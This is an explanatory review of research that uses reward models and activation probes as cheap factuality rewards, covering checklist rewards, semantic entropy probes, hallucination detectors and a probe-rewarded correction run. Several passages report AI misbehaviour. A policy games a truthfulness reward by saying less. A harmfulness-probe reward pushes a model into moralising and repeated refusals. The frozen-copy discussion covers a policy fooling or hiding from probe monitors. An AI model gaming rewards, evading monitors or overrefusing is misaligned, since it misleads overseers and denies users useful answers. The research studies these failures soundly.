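Li and colleagues turned the supported claims into checklists, removing duplicates and unimportant items to leave about 11 facts per question. During reinforcement learning, a 14-billion-parameter model compares the policy's answer with the checklist and marks each fact as consistent, contradicted or missing. Suppose a checklist on Meitner has ten facts, and an answer gets six right, contradicts two and omits two. The answer's recall reward is 6/10 = 0.6, and its precision reward is 6/8 = 0.75.

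A checklist doesn't cover claims that aren't on it, so a policy could add false ones without being penalized. The truthfulness reward model is meant to prevent this by giving every claim in the answer a score between 0 and 1. It is the base model, fine-tuned to distinguish supported claims from refuted ones by their text alone. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the verifier had marked 551,849 claims as supported, 26,392 as refuted and 114,808 as unsettled. Li and colleagues dropped the unsettled claims, repeated the refuted ones three times and kept two supported claims for every refuted one.

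On test sets with equal numbers of supported and refuted claims, the reward models were right 81.9% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 83.5% at 14 billion and 83.3% at 32 billion. The base models had most of this ability before fine-tuning, reaching 78.1%, 81.0% and 82.0% with only a few examples in the prompt.

The balanced test sets make the reward model look more useful for detecting errors than it would be on ordinary text. Refuted claims made up less than 5% of the settled claims from the 14-billion-parameter base model. If the reward model is right 83.5% of the time on both supported and refuted claims, about four in five of the claims it rejects in that mixture would be true. It also has to score unsettled claims, which are about a sixth of the total, although it wasn't trained on any.

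### Training results without retrieval

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B with several versions of the reward. The table compares the resulting policies with the untrained base model, prompted with ten examples, and with a policy trained directly on the FActScore verifier's scores. All the trained policies also received small rewards or penalties for general quality, length and format. In the second column, FActScore is the share of supported facts in a set of biographies. LongFact and LongWiki are question sets that call for long factual answers, and recall here measures whether an answer contains enough supported facts. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained policy's answer to the base model's.

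| Reward | FActScore | LongFact precision | LongFact recall | LongWiki recall | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.8% | 0.685 | 0.614 | 0.661 | – |
| FActScore verifier | 54.8% | 0.690 | 0.634 | 0.532 | 54.7% |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 0.672 | 0.729 | 0.678 | 95.0% |
| Truthfulness model only | 69.6% | 0.793 | 0.633 | 0.369 | 36.8% |
| Checklist and truthfulness model | 61.2% | 0.704 | 0.776 | 0.681 | 94.6% |

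The fourth row comes closest to replacing a slow verifier with a learned scorer. The reward model never looked anything up, yet a larger share of the policy's claims passed when a verifier with retrieval checked them. The policy achieved this partly by saying less, since its recall on LongWiki fell by almost half. On Factory, a harder set of questions, GPT-4.1 preferred its answers in only 15.3% of comparisons. Adding the checklist restored the recall but reduced precision somewhat.

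Training with the combined reward also produced a higher FActScore than training with the FActScore verifier as the reward. The FActScore reward had no term for completeness, so this result doesn't show that learned scorers are better rewards than verifiers. When training started from a model already fine-tuned on reasoning examples, the FActScore reward gave a higher FActScore than the combined reward (57.6% against 55.7%) but lower recall on LongFact (0.406 against 0.668).

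Training and evaluation were not independent, because Qwen2.5-72B labelled the reward model's training data and also judged the claims in all the factuality tests, mostly with the same Wikipedia index. If Qwen2.5-72B regularly accepts some kind of false claim, the reward model can learn that error, which will then show up as an improvement in the tests. GPT-4.1's preferences come from a different model, but they measure overall quality as well as accuracy.

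The method also can't teach the policy new facts. Li and colleagues say this is deliberate, because they want the model to express what it already knows. They acknowledge that the base model's knowledge may contain errors, which the Wikipedia labels only partly fix.

### What the preparation saves

The combined reward took 2.0 seconds per answer when many calls ran in parallel, compared with 10.6 for FActScore. When the calls ran one after another, it took 57.3 seconds, compared with 198.1 for FActScore. The reward used about 1,450 input tokens and no searches, while FActScore used about 56,000 tokens and 52 searches.

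Reward time fell from 1,056 to 127 seconds per training step, an 8.3-fold reduction that Li and colleagues describe as 5.4-fold. The 5.4 figure matches the reduction in time for the whole step, from 1,141 to 212 seconds. The whole step speeds up less because generating the answers and updating the policy take 85 seconds with either reward.

The 20 hours of preparation used four H100 processors, while training used sixteen. The savings during training therefore offset the preparation after about 20 steps when measured in processor-hours, or 78 when measured in elapsed time. Two passes through the 14-billion-parameter model's training questions take about 413 steps, enough to save more than 100 hours of elapsed time.

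### Small fact-checkers that receive a document

Several small fact-checkers from 2026 do not search, because the user supplies the document. Their tests measure only whether a model can compare a claim with a text. Given the right document, a small model can match a much larger one on these tests. *Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compares models on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 such tests. FaithLens, an 8-billion-parameter model distilled partly from DeepSeek-V3.2, had a macro-F1 of 86.4, compared with 84.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 86.1 for GPT-5.2. A 4-billion-parameter model that Yang and colleagues trained without distilling a state-of-the-art model reached 84.4.

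*ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter fact-checker trained on examples with written reasoning. GPT-4o-mini's verdicts differed from about 21% of the benchmark's labels, and the researchers trained only on examples where the verdict matched the label. This removes some wrong labels, but probably also many of the hardest claims.

Small fact-checking models already provide rewards for reinforcement learning. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports training a model to split text into claims, with the 7-billion-parameter Bespoke-MiniCheck chosen as the verifier because it was accurate and efficient enough. Yang and colleagues used their own detector to train a second model to write false answers that the detector would miss. When they removed the checks that an answer was false, the second model learned to write true answers instead, which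 the detector did not flag. Its reward reached 1.0, and the researchers found no hallucinations in the ten answers they inspected.

### Agreement and training results

A scorer that agrees more closely with the verifier should in principle train a better policy. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested this with ready-made language models as cheap judges. They trained Qwen3 models to answer medical, legal and financial questions, using rewards from a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. They then measured how well each judge agreed with three expensive models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, which also graded the trained policies.

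Agreement helped identify a very poor judge but was little help in choosing among the others. Training with LFM2 24B, a judge with an F1 of 0.54 on the hard medical questions, left the smallest policy well below its starting score. Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76 on those questions, but training with Gemma produced one of the best policies, while training with Qwen3 8B led to scores below the starting point. Qwen3 8B may have judged the policies poorly because they were so similar to it, but the study did not test for a cause.

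Cheap judges could still work well. Gemma 4 26B cost $0.45 per 1,000 graded answers, compared with $133.20 for Claude Opus 4.6, and policies trained with Gemma as the judge scored on average one point below those trained with the best judge tested. But Plesner and colleagues picked Gemma after seeing the training results, and they never trained a policy with any of the three expensive models.

They point out that F1 counts every criterion equally, while the reward gives some criteria more weight. GRPO also uses only the differences between answers to the same prompt. VeriFastScore's correlation of 0.80 is similarly limited because it pools answers to many prompts. A scorer could reach that correlation by giving lower scores to answers on prompts that tend to produce errors, even if it often ranked two answers to the same prompt in the wrong order.

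## Agreement studies: probes that read a model's activations

VeriFastScore reads about 4,000 tokens of search results before labeling the claims in an answer. A probe skips that step, but it can use only the information in the model's activations. Researchers have trained such probes on two kinds of labels that are slow to produce. One measures how much a model's repeated answers to the same question vary, and the other records what a second model finds when it searches the web.

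### Replacing ten samples with one

A language model that has no firm answer to a question tends to give different answers on different tries. Semantic entropy measures this variation. Suppose a model answers ten times which journal published Meitner and Frisch's paper on fission. Five answers name *Nature*, three name *Science* and two name *Naturwissenschaften*. A second model groups the answers by meaning, so that "Nature" and "It appeared in Nature" count as the same answer. The semantic entropy is

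−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.03

Ten answers with the same meaning would give 0, and ten with different meanings would give 2.30. The drawback is having to generate ten extra answers to every question.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to predict from the activations of one answer whether the semantic entropy was high or low. They made the labels by sampling ten answers to each question, so they didn't need to know the correct answers. In the later layers, the probes distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset. The probes did almost as well when they read only the activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written anything.

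Some of the highest values came from a dataset with many yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers, so a probe could do well just by recognising the type of question. But another test suggests that the probes respond to more than question type. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions fell too, although its training data had included no such passages.

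Kossen and colleagues also used the probes to detect wrong answers and compared them with probes trained directly on correctness. The two kinds performed about equally well on the datasets used for training. On other datasets, the AUROC of the entropy probes was 2.2 to 10.5 points higher, depending on the model, possibly because uncertainty is a property of the model while correctness depends on the outside world. The entropy probes still did worse than sampling ten answers. Both methods also miss wrong answers that the model gives consistently, since a model that names *Science* ten times out of ten has a semantic entropy of zero whether or not *Science* is correct.

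### Training on the results of web searches

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used labels that depend on the outside world. They had five open models write long answers to factual questions and gave each answer to Claude 4 Sonnet with web search. Claude marked the entities, such as names, dates and citations, and labelled each one as supported, not supported or impossible to settle. The researchers counted the last two groups as hallucinated. Labelling each answer took 45 seconds and cost about $0.70, or roughly $15,000 for the 22,000 long answers in the training data.

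They chose entities because when a verifier rewrites claims in its own words, the link between each claim and its original tokens is lost. An entity has a definite place in the text, so the probe can give every token a probability of belonging to a hallucinated entity. Often only part of an entity is wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002", so training begins by pushing all the tokens of an entity towards its label and gradually shifts to the highest-scoring token alone. By the end, training pushes for at least one high-scoring token in a false entity and low scores on every token in a true one. In testing, an entity's score is also the highest among its tokens.

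The simpler version is a linear probe that reads a layer about 95% of the way through the model. The other, called a LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the weights of the earlier layers to make the activations suit the task, so it is a cross between a probe and a small reward model. These additions can also change what the model writes. With them, Llama-3.1-8B's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 70.9% to 63.4%. A penalty for departing from the original model's outputs prevented this loss and lowered the probe's AUROC by only 0.004. The side effect would not matter if the probe ran on a separate copy of the model used only for scoring.

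The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.3-70B. Perplexity measures how little probability the model assigned to the token it generated, and token entropy measures how widely it spread probability over possible next tokens. HealthBench contains medical questions that call for long answers, TriviaQA has short trivia questions, and MATH has mathematics problems. The training data included nothing from HealthBench or MATH.

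| Method | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes have their largest advantage on long answers. On short answers, low-compute alternatives can do just as well. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, token entropy scored 0.94 and the linear probe scored 0.92.

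The TriviaQA figures are also weak evidence of how useful a probe would be as a reward. Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that a model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five. This removes borderline cases and leaves no question with both right and wrong answers, so a probe can do well just by recognising hard questions, which would not help with GRPO.

On LongFact, the linear probe catches 65% of the false entities and the LoRA probe 72%, at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. Obeso and colleagues also made Llama-3.3-70B abandon an answer whenever a token's score passed 0.5. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of attempted answers that were correct rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. But the model attempted only 19.1% of questions instead of 76.1%, so correct answers per 100 questions fell from about 21 to 10.

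### Asking the model directly

Obeso and colleagues tried the simpler method of asking the model whether it had made something up in a single sentence from its own answer. The AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 for short answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 for long ones. Fine-tuning the models to answer this question, using the same kind of labels, hardly helped.

Prasad and colleagues suggest several reasons why activations might contain information that a model doesn't use in its answers. The model also writes fiction, so it may not identify that a task calls for facts. Its earlier training may have rewarded fluent, confident answers because nobody could check them easily. Or the parts of the network that represent a fact as doubtful may have little influence on the parts that determine the next word. The detection results show only that a trained probe can extract the information, so they don't directly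 support any of these explanations.

### Transfer to other texts and models

Short answers are much easier to label than long ones, but they are poor training data for probes that must score long answers. On long answers, linear probes trained on trivia answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long answers, regardless of how many trivia examples they were trained on. On trivia answers, probes trained on long answers trailed those trained on trivia by less than 0.05.

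Transfer between models worked better. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe on each of the five models and tested it on text from the other four. The AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the value for the model's own text. Computing rewards from frozen activations also involves a probed model reading another model's text, since the unchanged base model reads what the policy writes.

All the probes did better on text from smaller models than on text from larger ones. Obeso and colleagues suggest this may be because a larger model states facts that the smaller model reading the text never learned. Probes on larger models did better overall, but they also had more trainable weights, which may account for some of the difference.

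For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC was similar within each category of entity, including dates, people and organisations. This suggests that the probe did not get a good AUROC only by learning which kinds of entity are often wrong, for example by giving every citation a high score and every country a low one.

### How often Claude's labels were wrong

Obeso and colleagues checked their labels in two ways. First, a person searched the web for 50 of the entities and agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of them. With so few examples, the true rate could be from about 71% to 92%.

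For the second check, they had a language model reword Wikipedia passages and insert 904 factual errors. Claude caught 729 of these (80.6%). It correctly labeled every inserted error that it marked as an entity, and missed the other 175 because it never marked them. Early training treats unmarked text as true but gives it a tenth of the weight of marked entities. Claude also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

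Those false alarms can make up a large share of the "hallucinated" labels. If 20 of every 100 marked entities were false and the same rates applied, Claude would flag all 20 plus about 13 of the 80 true ones, so nearly two in five of its flags would be wrong. The labels may be less accurate on ordinary answers, since Obeso and colleagues expect facts from Wikipedia to be easier to check than what a language model writes.

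The AUROC figures therefore measure agreement with Claude's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. Using labels from the stronger Claude Opus 4 on 224 test answers raised the AUROC by only about 0.01, so the probes had not simply learned one annotator's quirks. But two models from the same company may well make similar mistakes.

### Five million verdicts from Gemini

Prasad and colleagues started from LongFact++, a question set that Obeso and colleagues built to be ten times the size of LongFact. They had Gemma-3-12B write four answers to each of 21,064 questions and instructed it to include as many specific details as possible. Some calls to the verifier failed, which left 76,849 answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro then labelled them in two stages.

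1. **Extraction.** Working without search, Gemini listed every name, date, number, citation or other statement that somebody could check. Prasad and colleagues preferred too many claims to too few. The average answer yielded about 65, or nearly five million in all.
2. **Verification.** Gemini checked each claim with web search in two separate runs. To count as supported, a claim had to refer to something real and use it correctly in its context. If the two verdicts differed, the claim was labelled "insufficient information".

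Of the claims, 65.5% were supported (about 42 per answer), 22.9% were not supported (about 15) and 11.6% had insufficient information (about 8).

The second run catches verdicts that depend on chance, such as which pages a search returns. It can't catch a mistake that Gemini makes both times. The third group also includes claims that Gemini couldn't settle in either run, so the two runs disagreed on at most 11.6% of claims. The probe for detecting false claims predicts only the label "not supported", whereas Obeso and colleagues also counted unsettled entities as hallucinated, so its AUROC figures are not directly comparable with theirs.

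Prasad and colleagues needed a second set of labels for attempts to repair false claims. They showed Gemma each of the 1.14 million unsupported claims, told it that a grader had flagged the claim as a possible hallucination, and asked it to maintain, correct or retract it. Gemma maintained 39.5% of the claims, corrected 47.7% and retracted 12.8%. Gemini then graded the corrections and retractions, again with web search.

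Only 14.7% of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, and 72.9% failed to address it. Retractions are easier, and 69.4% withdrew the right part of the claim. In an example from a later test, a model gave false former names for the hip-hop group the Fugees but correctly said that the group formed in South Orange. Its retraction withdrew both the names and the place, so Gemini graded it as incorrect.

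### The four probes

| Probe | What it predicts | Layers | Design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it | 20 | Small transformer with four layers |
| Classification | Whether a claim is unsupported | 20 and 30 | Attention probe with 16 heads |
| Correction | Which of five grades Gemini would give a correction | 20 | Attention probe with 32 heads |
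| Retraction | Which of three grades Gemini would give a retraction | 20 and 30 | Attention probe with 8 heads |

The localization probe replaces Gemini for extraction, and the classification probe replaces it for verification. The main part of the reward is the probability that the other two probes, for correction and retraction, assign to the best grade. Prasad and colleagues trained the correction probe on 489,260 graded corrections and the retraction probe on 138,498 graded retractions.

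Gemma-3-12B has 48 layers, so all four probes read activations from the middle of the network, far from the late layer that Obeso and colleagues used. Kossen and colleagues found that middle layers often worked best when answers were full sentences. They suggest that the last layers mostly hold information about the next word, which often has little to do with whether the whole answer is right.

### How an attention probe combines tokens

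A claim has several tokens but needs a single score. The entity probes of Obeso and colleagues take the highest token score. An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. For one head, the calculation is

k_t = K h_t and v_t = V h_t

α_t = exp(q · k_t / √d) / Σ_u exp(q · k_u / √d)

score = σ(w · Σ_t α_t v_t)

Here h_t is the activation vector of token t, rescaled to a standard size. Training adjusts the matrices K and V and the vectors q and w, and d is the number of entries in q. The weights α_t are positive and add up to 1, and tokens whose k_t points in the same direction as q get the most weight. The sum over t runs through the tokens of the claim, and σ is the logistic function as before.

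Suppose each word in "published in *Science*" is one token, and w · v_t is −1 for "published", −1 for "in" and 2 for "Science", where positive values point towards an unsupported claim. With equal weights, the sum is 0 and the score is 0.5. If the probe has learned weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the sum is 1.4 and the score rises to 0.80, because the uninformative words dilute the evidence from the journal's name less.

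The classification probe does this with 16 heads, each with its own q, and joins the results before the final sum. It treats the activations from layers 20 and 30 as one sequence, so a claim with three tokens supplies six vectors. The probe reads only the claim's activations, but Gemma's layers have already mixed information from earlier tokens into each one, so the activations for "she" can reflect that the paragraph is about Meitner.

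### From the validation set to live text

The classification probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out answers from the base model, with Gemini marking where each claim began and ended. When the probe monitors a trained policy as it writes, the activations come from the policy, whose weights have changed in training, and the localization probe marks the claims instead of Gemini. The classification probe gets the wrong tokens if the localization probe cuts off the one wrong word in a claim or merges two claims, and it never scores a claim that the localization probe misses.

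Prasad and colleagues measured the precision of 0.85 and recall of 0.56 under these conditions, at a threshold of 0.7, in answers where the policy inserted its corrections as it wrote. When they left the corrections out of the text, precision was 0.88 and recall was 0.61.

Their results for the untrained model help separate the effects of the two changes. Before training, the policy is the base model, so only the marking of claims differs from the validation setting. Recall was already down to about 0.62, with or without corrections in the text. Without corrections, training lowered it only to 0.61, so the altered activations had little effect. With corrections, recall fell from 0.62 to 0.56, possibly because these answers contained fewer false claims and the remaining ones were harder to detect.

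The choice of threshold could explain most of the rest. Without corrections in the text, the trained policy's answers had about 1.3 false alarms each, out of roughly 48 claims that Gemini had not labelled as unsupported, so the false-positive rate was under 3%. If the two groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.94 would imply a recall of about 60% at that rate. The probe may therefore rank claims on live text almost as well as it did in validation. A lower threshold would catch more false claims but also raise more false alarms.

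Recall here also means only the share of unsupported claims on Gemini's initial list that the probe flagged. Prasad and colleagues ran Gemini's extraction and verification on the new answers to produce this list, then matched it with the passages the probe had flagged. If a flagged passage matched nothing on the list, Gemini searched again, and the flag counted as correct if this second check found the passage unsupported. These extra errors raised the precision but did not count towards recall. Neither figure includes errors that both Gemini and the probe missed.

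### The manual audit

Gemini supplied the training labels and also graded the results, so Prasad and colleagues reviewed more than 500 randomly chosen examples by hand, covering the labels for claims and the grades for corrections and retractions. For each example, they repeated the web search, checked that the claim had sensible boundaries and decided whether the label fitted the context.

They do not report how many labels were wrong. A single random sample of 500 would have been enough to estimate an error rate of 15% to within about three percentage points. But the checks took place throughout the project and covered two labelling tasks, so they may not amount to one sample of the final data. The error rates that Obeso and colleagues measured can't replace the missing figure, because they come from a different model that checked each entity only once.

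The direction of Gemini's errors is also unknown, and it affects how to interpret the precision of 0.85. Suppose that a tenth of the flags Gemini judged correct were on claims that are actually true, and that Gemini never rejected a correct flag. The real precision would then be 0.85 × 0.9, or about 0.77, and nearly a quarter of the claims that the policy is asked to correct or retract would be true.

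## A full training run: probe scores as the reward for correcting false claims

Prasad and colleagues used their four probes to train Gemma-3-12B to correct false claims in its own answers. Whenever the classification probe flagged a claim, the policy wrote a short correction or retraction, and one of the two reward probes scored that text. Because the reward never depended on how accurate an answer was, any improvement in the policy's first drafts was a side effect. After 360 updates, answers contained 58% fewer uncorrected false claims than the original model's, but only when the probes ran alongside the policy as it wrote.

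### One training step

The run used three copies of Gemma. Training updated the first, which was the policy. The second was frozen, and it supplied activations for the probes and also acted as a judge. The third was the reference for the penalty on drifting. Prasad and colleagues replaced this reference with the current policy every 192 updates, so the penalty did not keep the policy close to its starting point for the whole run.

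1. **Generate.** The policy answers 32 questions from LongFact++ 16 times each, which gives 512 answers.
2. **Flag.** The frozen copy reads the answers. The localization probe marks the claims, and the classification probe flags those that score 0.7 or more. An average answer has about 12 flagged claims at the start of training, far more than one update needs, so a random sample of 2,048 goes forward.
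3. **Repair.** The policy makes 32 attempts at each flagged claim, using the same prompt as in the data collection. It writes down its reasoning, chooses to maintain, correct or retract the claim, and adds a short continuation that deals only with that claim. An attempt averages about 180 tokens.
4. **Judge.** The frozen copy checks whether each attempt is readable, does what its label says and is specific enough to be useful.
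5. **Score.** The correction or retraction probe reads the frozen copy's activations on the attempt and predicts how Gemini would grade it.
6. **Update.** The 32 attempts at one claim form a group for calculating advantages. Groups in which every attempt earned the same reward drop out. A random 1,024 of the remaining groups make up the batch of 32,768 attempts.

To save time, the policy writes four batches at once and is then updated four times. By the last update, it differs slightly from the version that wrote the text. The training method, CISPO, compensates by weighting each token by how much more or less probable it has become, up to a maximum weight of 4.

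Over 360 updates, the policy learned from about 11.8 million attempts. Gemini had graded about 660,000 attempts to train the two reward probes, so the probes scored roughly 18 attempts during training for each one Gemini had graded.

### What the frozen copy protects

The probes read the frozen copy, so changes in the policy's own activations don't affect its reward, which depends only on the words it wrote. *Drop the Act* (2026) reuses this design to discourage reasoning steps that a model writes for show.

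The policy can still learn to write text that scores well without being good. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a LessWrong essay about training against a model's internals, separates these two ways of fooling a probe. As safeguards against misleading text, the essay cites the probes' simplicity and the judges' checks. It suggests that the policy also had an easy honest option, since a model can state what it knows and otherwise admit ignorance.

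*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) used a similar frozen-copy reward to make models less harmful. A Llama model's activations stayed within 3% of their original size, but with extended training the answers turned into long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still received low harmfulness scores.

Prasad and colleagues found no sign that their policy had learned to hide anything in its activations. They used the reward probes to choose the best of 32 attempts, once with the trained policy's activations and once with the frozen copy's. Gemini graded about 55% of the repairs as successful in both cases. The researchers acknowledge that longer training might change this.

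### The reward rule

The main text of *Features as Rewards* describes the reward as a product of readability, substance and the probe's score, but the rule in the appendix has more cases. In the table, "score" means the probability that the probe assigns to Gemini's best grade, and λ is a multiplier that changes during training.

| Attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Unreadable, badly formatted or too long | −0.2 |
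| Mentions "the student" or "the grader", or is too vague | 0 |
| Does something other than its label says | 0 |
| Correction as specific as the original claim | Score, kept between 0.1 and 0.95 |
| Less specific correction | Score, kept between 0.1 and 0.65 |
| Retraction | 0.65 × (score − λ), with the part in brackets kept between 0.1 and 0.95 |

The judges assess only form. Under their instructions, a correction can count as substantive even if it is wrong, so only the probe reflects Gemini's assessment of the facts. The rule gives no positive reward for maintaining a claim.

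Two of the interventions that Prasad and colleagues published show how the rule works. Gemini's grades for them are also published, but the judges' verdicts and probe scores below are invented.

The policy had cited a 1984 book by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant called *Machine Learning*. The policy's correction was that no such book exists and that Valiant's main contributions appeared in research papers during the 1980s. Gemini graded this as fixed. The correction is readable and identifies the error, so it passes the first checks. But the original claim included a title, a publisher and a year, while the replacement mentions only "research papers", so the strictest judge would probably reject it. A probe score of 0.80 would then give a reward of 0.65. A correction that named Valiant's 1984 paper, "A Theory of the Learnable", could have received the full 0.80.

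The policy had given names and occupations for the parents of the YouTuber PewDiePie. It then wrote that it didn't know their names and that the reader should check them. Gemini graded this as a correct retraction. With a score of 0.90 and λ at 0.20, the reward is 0.65 × (0.90 − 0.20) = 0.455.

Corrections and retractions of the same claim are in the same group, so each is compared with the group's average reward. Suppose that 8 of the 32 attempts at the Valiant claim are good corrections that get a reward of 0.65, 12 are retractions that get 0.455, and 12 are vague corrections that get 0. The average is 0.333, so the advantage is +0.317 for the good corrections, +0.122 for the retractions and −0.333 for the vague corrections. Training makes good corrections and retractions more probable, and the policy learns to retract when it can't produce a convincing correction.

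### Keeping the policy from retracting everything

A retraction is much easier than a correction, because the policy only has to identify what is wrong. Without a counterweight, it could earn steady rewards by retracting every flagged claim. Prasad and colleagues wanted about 60 corrections for every 40 retractions, and they adjusted λ after each round of attempts to get there:

new λ = old λ + 0.2 × (share of retractions − 0.4)

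The multiplier λ starts at 0 and cannot exceed 1. If 90% of the valid attempts are retractions, λ rises by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and every retraction is worth less in the next round.

The multiplier can also reduce the reward for retractions too much. With λ at 0, a retraction that scores 0.90 earns 0.585, so a correction has to score above 0.585 to beat it. Once λ passes about 0.75, the same retraction earns less than 0.1, which is the minimum for any correction that passes the judges. At that point the policy does better by guessing at a correction than by retracting the claim.

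The published results at different stages of training show these effects. The percentages below are for false claims that the probes had correctly flagged. The policy tried once to correct each one, and these attempts were left out of the answer. All figures are averages over three random seeds.

| Updates | Fixed | Correctly retracted | Unsupported claims in the average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
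| 0 | 4.2% | 12.9% | 17.5 |
| 60 | 2.6% | 50.3% | 17.5 |
| 96 | 9.9% | 20.9% | 17.3 |
| 180 | 12.4% | 31.9% | 16.4 |
| 360 | 16.5% | 35.7% | 15.8 |

In the first 60 updates, the policy learned to retract claims and almost stopped correcting them. By update 96, successful retractions had dropped by more than half, probably because λ had risen, and many of the corrections that replaced them failed. Retractions and corrections then improved together.

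The combined success rate was 53% after 60 updates and 52% after 360. The last 300 updates thus replaced some retractions with corrections, which are more useful to a reader, without raising the total. The whole decline in unsupported claims in the policy's first drafts also happened during these updates. Learning to correct claims may have led the policy to make fewer unsupported ones in its first drafts, but no experiment tested this.

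### Where the 58% comes from

Prasad and colleagues tested the policy on 999 new questions. Gemini extracted and verified the claims in each answer, as it had for the training data. The untrained model averaged 17.5 unsupported claims per answer. Based on the published averages, the reduction breaks down as follows.

- **The policy itself (10 points).** Without any help from the probes, the trained policy wrote 15.8 unsupported claims per answer.
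- **Repairs placed in the text (35 points).** When the probes interrupted the policy and its repairs became part of the answer, the number of unsupported claims fell to 9.6.
- **Claims resolved (13 points).** The probes caught 5.4 of those 9.6 claims, and the policy fixed or correctly retracted 3.1 of them. It also challenged 0.9 true claims per answer, each of which counts as a new error. That leaves 9.6 − 3.1 + 0.9 = 7.4.

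The drop from 17.5 to 7.4 is a 58% reduction. Someone who downloaded the trained weights and used them like any other model would get only the first part of that, a 10% reduction.

The largest part of the reduction in unsupported claims comes from the policy writing fewer of them in the first place. Once an answer contains a correction, the policy no longer builds on the original error, and it may write more cautiously from then on. It also makes slightly fewer claims per answer (59.1 instead of 63.6), but this explains only a little of the effect, because the unsupported share of all claims fell from 25% to 16%.

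The resolved claims remain in the answer. The policy writes the false claim, adds a phrase such as "actually, let me check that", and then corrects or retracts it. The average answer contains about six of these interruptions, which readers may find hard to follow. The 58% figure does not reflect this difficulty.

### What each component contributes

For the headline result, the policy wrote 32 repairs for each flagged claim. A majority vote chose the action, and the reward probes picked the best repair that used it. The table compares this method with simpler versions. The figures are averages over three seeds, except for the fine-tuned model, which had one. Some of the components were calculated from the published counts.

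| Version | Policy | Repairs in text | Claims resolved | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, best of 32 repairs | 10 | 35 | 13 | 58% |
| Trained, one repair | 10 | 35 | 12 | 57% |
| Trained, one repair, kept out of the text | 10 | 0 | 21 | 31% |
| Untrained, one repair | 0 | 26 | 5 | 31% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −1 | 33 | 8 | 39% |

Sampling 32 repairs per claim instead of one adds only one or two percentage points. For an answer with six flagged claims, 32 repairs of 180 tokens per claim add up to about 35,000 tokens, several times the length of the answer. A user could reasonably sample one repair per claim and keep nearly all the benefit. The probes that detect false claims are still necessary, because without them there would be no interruptions.

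The untrained model with the same probes already reached 31%. Even poor repairs reduced later errors, either because they showed the model that its text was unreliable or because they kept it from elaborating on a false claim. The difference between the second and fourth rows, about 25 points, is the fairest measure of what training added to the full system.

Supervised fine-tuning is the most informative comparison because it used the same Gemini verdicts without a learned scorer. Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma to imitate repairs from the probes' training data. They made 2,756 updates of 128 examples each, or two passes through about 176,000 examples, which matches the number of repairs Gemini had graded as successful. The model cut unsupported claims by 39.4% with repairs in the text and by 9.6% with repairs kept out of it. An earlier attempt that used only corrections had raised the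 share of fixed claims by just two to four percentage points.

Imitating good repairs did not improve the fine-tuned model's first drafts, a side effect that reinforcement learning did have. Prasad and colleagues print the change as −0.01%, but the components add up to the published totals only if it was about −1.3%. The reinforcement learning run was also much larger, training the policy on 11.8 million attempts. A scorer that needs little compute makes that many attempts practical, which is part of the case for using one.

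### Asking Gemma to grade itself

A probe might be unnecessary if Gemma could grade repairs by reading them. Prasad and colleagues tested this on the untrained model. They sampled up to 256 repairs for each flagged claim and chose one either with the reward probes or by asking Gemma to rate each repair out of 10. Neither method used a web search.

With a single repair, 17% of flagged false claims ended up fixed or correctly retracted. Using the probes to choose among 256 repairs raised that to 34%, while using Gemma's own ratings raised it to 22%. Not counting retractions, the share of claims fixed rose from 4.2% to 14.0% with the probes but only to 5.8% with the ratings. Gemma's activations therefore contained information about the quality of a repair that its written ratings did not reflect.

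In an earlier version of the project, Prasad and colleagues trained a policy with Gemma's ratings as the reward, and the policy hallucinated more than before. They considered this run too expensive to repeat with the final method, so there is no like-for-like training comparison.

Two other comparisons are missing. Nobody trained the policy on Gemini's own grades, even for a short run, so it is unclear how much the probes' errors hurt the results. Nor did anyone train it with the judges alone and a constant score in place of the probe. Such a policy would also learn to stop defending flagged claims and to write specific repairs. This run would have shown how much of the improvement came from the factual information in the probe scores and how much from rewarding the policy for doubting whatever the detector flagged.

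### Side effects on other abilities

Without repairs in the text, the trained policy made 63.4 claims per answer and the original model made 63.6, so the trained policy did not reduce its errors by saying less. A policy can easily do that, as Li and colleagues' policy did when they rewarded only truthfulness. Gemini compared the two models' answers for accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity, and rated the trained policy's better in 508 of 999 cases.

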